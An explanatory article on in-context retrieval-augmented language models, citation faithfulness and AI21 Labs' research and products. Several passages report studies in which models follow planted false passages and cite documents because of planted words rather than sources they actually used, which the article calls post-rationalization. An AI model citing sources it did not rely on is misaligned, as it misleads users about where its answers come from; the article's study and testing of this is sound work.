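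Earlier experiments disagreed about whether models follow a passage that contradicts their training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes one such disagreement to differences in how convincing the false passages were. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) only swapped a name in the passage, models still gave the answer learned in training 47% of the time. When other researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. The problem persists in newer models such as GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on tasks that require a model's own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction.

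Completely removing a model's tendency to follow retrieved text over what it learned in training would be a mistake, because in-context retrieval depends on it. A model that learned that the World Cup has 32 teams has to follow a retrieved passage that says it has 48. The method cannot distinguish that passage from a well-written false one, so its accuracy depends on the quality of the document collection and the retriever.

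Adding worked examples to the prompt helps models detect many more conflicting passages and unanswerable questions without any training, but they still miss many. Park, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning*, which built directly on in-context retrieval. On Natural Questions, without examples, Llama 3 70B detected 10.7% of planted conflicts between passages. With three ordinary examples and two that contained conflicts, it detected 35.2%. GPT-3.5 identified 45.6% of unanswerable questions without examples and 67.3% with three.

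### A passage in the prompt is only a candidate source

Ram and colleagues did not measure attribution. Their system produces no citations, and none of their scores depends on whether a passage supports the text that follows it. Users of the method can record which passage was in the prompt when the model produced each token, which they cannot do with an ordinary language model. But this record does not establish where a statement came from. LLaMA-33B answered 58.3% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with no passages, so a correct answer given with two passages in the prompt may still come from what the model learned in training.

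Frequent searching makes the record harder to interpret. At the recommended stride of four tokens, a 24-token sentence takes six searches, so the model may write it using up to six different passages in turn. When a passage is replaced, the words generated with it stay in the prefix and influence what comes next. By the end of the sentence, the passage that led to its main claim may no longer be in the prompt.

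To turn the record into citations, a developer would need a rule for choosing among these passages and a way to check that the chosen passage supports the sentence. AI21's web post therefore describes something the method could help to build, but that Ram and colleagues had not built or tested.

### Correct and faithful citations

Even a system that cites its passages can mislead readers about where its answers come from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. If a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved document that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

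A reader can check whether a citation is correct by opening the source, but it takes an experiment to test whether it is faithful, meaning that the model actually used that source. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They had it answer questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved documents, then copied a short cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, into a different document and ran the model again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, they took this as a sign that it was matching words rather than citing what it had used.

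The model did so in 12% of cases when the altered document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63–70% of the time. The headline figure of "up to 57%" is therefore one model's highest rate across these conditions and does not estimate how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

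Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They compared how often a model cites a passage with planted words and without them:

$$\text{Attr}=P(\text{cite}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cite}\mid\text{control})$$

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, even though the article on Ledger was still there.

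Planting words in retrieved passages that the model had not cited moved the citation for 52 of 371 claims on Natural Questions, or 14.0%. The rates on three other sets of questions were 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9%. The control rate was zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, in which the model had not cited these passages. When the model had already cited a passage for another sentence, it cited that passage 79–90% of the time after planting and 100% of the time without planting, so planting did not raise the rate.

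Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, including Search-R1, that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. On Natural Questions their rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, and one agent, R-Search, was 3.0 points worse than the original on a set of web-based questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. All the models received the same five passages and could not search for themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents cite better when they choose their own evidence.

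It is hard to say whether the planted-words test's figure is too high or too low. It may be too high because the passage does contain the words once they are added, so a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it happens. The figure may also be too low, since a model that answers from memory and then picks the best supporting passage would pass the test, even though this is clearly post-rationalization. The test does show that some citations follow wording and that training for correct answers does not guarantee faithful citation.

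### What a deployer should check

Anyone deploying in-context retrieval should first test the retriever on real questions and the actual document collection. The basic measure is how often the passages given to the model contain the answer. Published scores for DPR or BM25 on Wikipedia are a poor substitute, particularly for a retriever trained on questions like those in the benchmark.

The next test compares a model's accuracy with and without retrieved passages, using the same questions and instructions as similar as possible. It should count the answers that retrieval makes wrong separately from those it corrects. The test set also needs questions that the collection cannot answer and a few passages with deliberate errors, because a model that properly declines unanswerable questions may still repeat errors from a passage.

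If the system gives citations, a person or a program has to check whether each cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. Researchers often use a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another, but it will miss some errors, so human readers should check a sample of the citations and look for important claims that have none.

Finally, the deployer should alter the relevant fact in a cited passage and run the model again. If the model repeats its old answer with the same citation, the citation is wrong and the model probably answered from memory. The deployer can also test for word matching by adding a few words to an uncited passage and comparing the result with a run without them. Khan and Bhuyan did all their experiments on free Kaggle hardware, so even a small team can afford these checks.

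## The paper's place in AI21's work on reliability

"In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models" was one of four papers AI21 Labs researchers posted between April 2022 and January 2023 that started from the idea of keeping a large language model's weights fixed and improving what surrounds it. Levine, Shashua, Leyton-Brown and Shoham co-wrote all four.

### Building around a frozen model

*Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues, 2022) gave the main argument against fine-tuning. Training a model further for some tasks makes it worse at others, and adding a task later can mean retraining on all of them. A frozen model keeps its abilities, and developers can add new ones as separate components.

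One of their experiments is a direct forerunner of in-context retrieval. At the time, the best systems for answering questions from Wikipedia used a fairly small model, typically under a billion parameters, fine-tuned to read about 100 retrieved passages at once. Levine and colleagues used AI21's much larger Jurassic-1 models without changing their weights. These models had room for only about 17 passages, so they trained a small reranker to choose them. With the 7-billion-parameter model, reranking raised the share of questions whose answer appeared in the model's input from 77.2% to 80.4%. The 17-billion-parameter model answered 51.6% of Natural Questions correctly, about the same as a leading fine-tuned reader (51.4%) that used the same retriever and read all 100 passages.

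Levine and colleagues' work with a frozen model still involved training. Besides the reranker, they used prompt tuning, which learns a short series of vectors to put in front of the input. Ram and colleagues put plain text there instead, which is simpler but may reduce accuracy. On the same set of questions, their unchanged LLaMA-33B scored 32.3% with two passages. The gap between the two results is large, but the experiments used different models and different numbers of passages, so it doesn't measure how much the tuning helped.

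Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022), in *MRKL Systems*, extended the idea beyond documents. In their design, a router sends each input to the module best able to handle it, such as a calculator, a database or a general language model. They tested this routing by tuning a prompt for a 7-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 model to pick the numbers and the operation out of a question and pass them to a calculator. After training on single-digit sums only, the system got additions of up to nine digits right. GPT-3 had no calculator, and its accuracy fell from 100% on two-digit additions to 9.3% on five-digit ones.

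The calculator itself makes no mistakes, so every error came from giving it the wrong input. Such errors could be common, as when a model trained on numerals got only 15.6% of questions right on a test that spelled the numbers out in words. In-context retrieval can similarly fail in its search, and the passage it finds can also be false.

The fourth paper dealt with the limit on input length. Ratner, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models*, split a long text into several windows and numbered the tokens in each from the same starting position, so that the model never met a position it hadn't seen in training. Tokens in one window can't draw on the other windows, but the question at the end can draw on all of them. If a model handles $N$ tokens and the question takes up $T$, then $B$ windows allow a total input of

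$$B\,(N-T)+T$$

tokens. With a 2,048-token model, a 48-token question and three windows, that comes to 6,048.

Ratner and colleagues mostly filled the extra space with worked examples. With three windows, the largest Jurassic-1 model sorted banking queries into 77 categories with 70.9% accuracy, up from 55.3%. They also found that processing several retrieved documents in parallel helped.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University were more critical. In *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows*, they pointed out that the classification tests lacked a simple, strong baseline, a weighted sum of separate predictions, which sounds much like REPLUG's averaging. They also found that parallel windows made multi-step reasoning worse, leading to misread questions and false inferences. This is a serious problem for retrieval, since one of the main reasons to supply several documents is to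 connect facts across them.

Of the four methods, only basic in-context retrieval needs neither training nor access to the model's internals. The frozen reader needs a tuned prompt, MRKL needs a trained router, and parallel windows require changes to how the model processes its input.

### From papers to products

AI21 went on to sell services that closely resemble this research. The closest in form is Contextual Answers, which the company launched with the post *Introducing Contextual Answers*. A business uploads its documents, and the service searches them using each question as the query, then answers from what it finds. For example, when asked how many days an employee can work from home, it replies "Two days a week" if a policy document says so. If no document contains the answer, it is supposed to return an empty response.

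The service also returns the sources "used as context", which AI21 presents as attribution. As with in-context retrieval, this list doesn't show which of those sources the model relied on.

AI21 offered retrieval as a separate service, RAG Engine. According to AI21 Labs' *The Promise of RAG*, it splits up a customer's documents, finds the most relevant pieces and passes them to a language model. That model could be the general-purpose Jurassic-2 or a specialised one such as Contextual Answers.

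Passing retrieved text to Jurassic-2 is in-context retrieval in the broad sense, but AI21's descriptions of the two services don't mention the paper. The services search in response to a question, whereas Ram and colleagues searched every few tokens throughout a text. RAG Engine matches by meaning instead of using BM25, the method Ram and colleagues favoured. Contextual Answers is a model built for one task, though the paper's main aim was to use existing models unchanged. Lazaridou and colleagues had also put search results into a prompt before AI21 did. The products resemble the paper's method and came from the same company, but this isn't evidence that AI21 deployed that method.

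AI21 moved further from off-the-shelf models with Jamba, a model family it built itself and first released in March 2024. Jamba combines the usual transformer design with a newer one, Mamba, that uses less memory on long inputs. Contrary Research's August 2025 profile of the company put Jamba's limit at 256,000 tokens, or up to 800 pages, compared with the 1,024 tokens Ram and colleagues had worked with. *Conversational RAG*, a lesson in a course on Jamba, suggests using the space for more retrieved passages, longer ones, or whole documents. This eases the shortage of space that reranking and parallel windows were meant to manage, but it also lets in more passages that could mislead the model.

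Maestro, launched in March 2025, returned to the earlier idea of building around a model, which may come from another company. The user states a task and a list of requirements, and Maestro breaks the task into steps and checks each step against the requirements. Contrary Research reports that the output includes a score for how well it meets each requirement and a note of any it fails. Maestro can also use company data, according to AI21 Labs' *AI21 Launches Maestro on Amazon VPC*, so retrieval may be one part of a job.

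Maestro's design has more in common with MRKL than with in-context retrieval. By 2026 the resemblance had grown. AI Engineer's *AI21 Labs* describes Maestro as choosing among models for each call to balance cost and quality, whereas MRKL's router chose mainly between kinds of tool and was not meant to save money on each call.

### Accuracy claims and measurements

AI21 often promised more than its evidence supported. In a web post about in-context retrieval, it equated the gain with using a model four times as large, but the figure in the published paper was two to three times. On a product page, *Question Answering AI That's Grounded in Your Organization's Knowledge*, it promised answers "100% based" on a customer's data and described them as truthful and correct. But an answer that matches a company's documents can still be wrong if the documents are out of date.

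AI21 tested Contextual Answers against other models in *AI21's Contextual Answers Outperforms Leading Foundation Models on Question Answering Tasks*, using 1,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public benchmark that pairs each question with a passage. Half of the questions had no answer in the passage. AI21 reported that its model beat GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and three others at answering correctly, recognising unanswerable questions and keeping to the point.

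This is better evidence than a slogan, and declining to answer is the right thing to test. But AI21 ran the comparison on its own product, and the test supplied the passage, so it didn't measure the search that customers also depend on. The general models often declined in their own words instead of using the phrase they had been given, so AI21's staff had to find those replies by hand, and any they missed would have counted against the competitors. The result also supports training a specialised model, more or less the opposite of the position taken in the frozen-model papers.

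Contrary Research cites AI21's internal evaluations, in which Maestro improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by up to 50%, a best-case figure, and brought OpenAI's o3-mini to 95%. Shoham's statement that organisations using Jamba saw "almost zero errors" came with an example of a customer, the digital bank One Zero, but no error rate. Shashua also founded One Zero, so the bank is hardly an independent source.

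### Reliability as a business strategy

AI21 used "reliability" to describe systems that businesses could trust with work where mistakes are expensive. In *Yoav Shoham*, an interview with the Israeli business newspaper Globes, Shoham said that a company whose AI is brilliant 95% of the time and talks nonsense the other 5% is "dead". By that standard, 95% accuracy with o3-mini would not be enough. Much would depend on whether Maestro flags the remaining failures so that a person can deal with them.

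AI21 argued that this called for specialised systems with fewer hallucinations, and that its rivals were pursuing "one-size-fits-all" models. According to Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers*, critics saw in the strategy Shashua's habit of trying to educate the market instead of adapting to it, which they also associated with Mobileye, the driver-assistance company he co-founded. AI21's answer was essentially that its customers wanted something different. Shoham had already told reporters who asked about Jamba's poor showing on public leaderboards (107th and 141st on one in August 2025) that enterprises "don't pay much attention to these rankings".

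The strategy did not succeed commercially. Industry estimates cited by Calcalist put AI21's annual revenue below $50 million for several years, compared with recent annualised figures of about $400 million for Mistral and $200 million for Cohere. In May 2026 AI21 announced that it would lay off 110 of its 180 employees and stop developing Jamba, leaving Maestro as its only active product line. Calcalist's sources said that Nebius, a cloud company, was paying tens of millions of dollars, mainly to hire the engineers. AI21 denied that it had been sold and called the deal a commercial partnership in which Nebius would add Maestro to its cloud services.

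All of this is weak evidence about whether grounding works. Calcalist also blames the company's spread across several businesses, including a consumer writing assistant, and the cost of competing with much richer rivals, many of which use retrieval too.

The two remaining founders, Shoham and Ori Goshen, looked back on the crisis in Gilad's *We Went Through Five Stages of Grief in an Hour* (2026), a Globes interview from that November. By then AI21 had changed its business focus four times. The founders discussed their mistakes, a "healthy" parting from Shashua, and a new product that had won Nvidia's backing.

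### Shashua's role and later work

In July 2026, Shashua told AI21 that he intended to leave the company and its board (Orbach, *After Layoffs of More Than 60% of Staff*, 2026). Later that month he told the news site ynet that he had taken a step back three or four years earlier and had now made it formal (Shahaf, *Amnon Shashua*, 2026). That would mean he stepped back between mid-2022 and mid-2023, a period that includes the release of the preprint on in-context retrieval in January 2023.

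Co-authorship therefore doesn't show what Shashua contributed or how closely he was involved. Goshen did say that Shashua and Shoham, as scientists, were more involved in the company's science than he was. In September 2023, well after the preprint, Shashua was still explaining AI21's strategy to the press as its chairman.

That interview, Globes' *Amnon Shashua* (2023), is better evidence of his own views. He said that AI21 had significantly reduced hallucinations, partly by referring the language model to external repositories. For example, he said a model asked about his lectures would do better if it could consult a database of them. This is an argument for grounding, though he gave no figures and didn't mention the paper. He also said that language models had a "glass ceiling" because they had not been trained for the kind of abstraction that produced relativity or calculus. He expected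 that abstraction from the next stage of AI.

Late in 2023 Shashua co-founded a company to work on that next stage, now called doubleAI. Levine, joint first author of the in-context retrieval paper, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a co-author of the frozen-model and MRKL papers, also work there. In June 2026, Gilad's *Amnon Shashua Claims* (2026) reported that the company had made one of Nvidia's software libraries 3.5 times faster and found many previously undetected faults in it. Shashua credited the results to a new method of training models. In November he announced that doubleAI had solved a 38-year-old problem in graph theory.

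His view of what AI can do had changed by then. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026), he called recent results an "AlphaGo Zero moment" for mathematics, after the program whose Go moves had baffled experts. He was especially struck by Claude's solution to Valiant's Hypothesis, a problem about the limits of computation open since 1979, because it used tools he thought no human mathematician would have chosen.

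This kind of work needs a different way of handling errors. Grounding gives a model a trusted text and relies on the model to read it correctly. With code, a developer can run the new version, compare its output with the old one and time it. A mathematician can check a proof step by step. Neither needs a document that already contains the answer. But a faster library and a solved problem are individual successes, and they don't establish a limit on how often the system fails. This approach also can't replace grounding for the questions AI21's customers were asking, because a model can't work out how many days a company lets people work from home without seeing the policy, however well it reasons.
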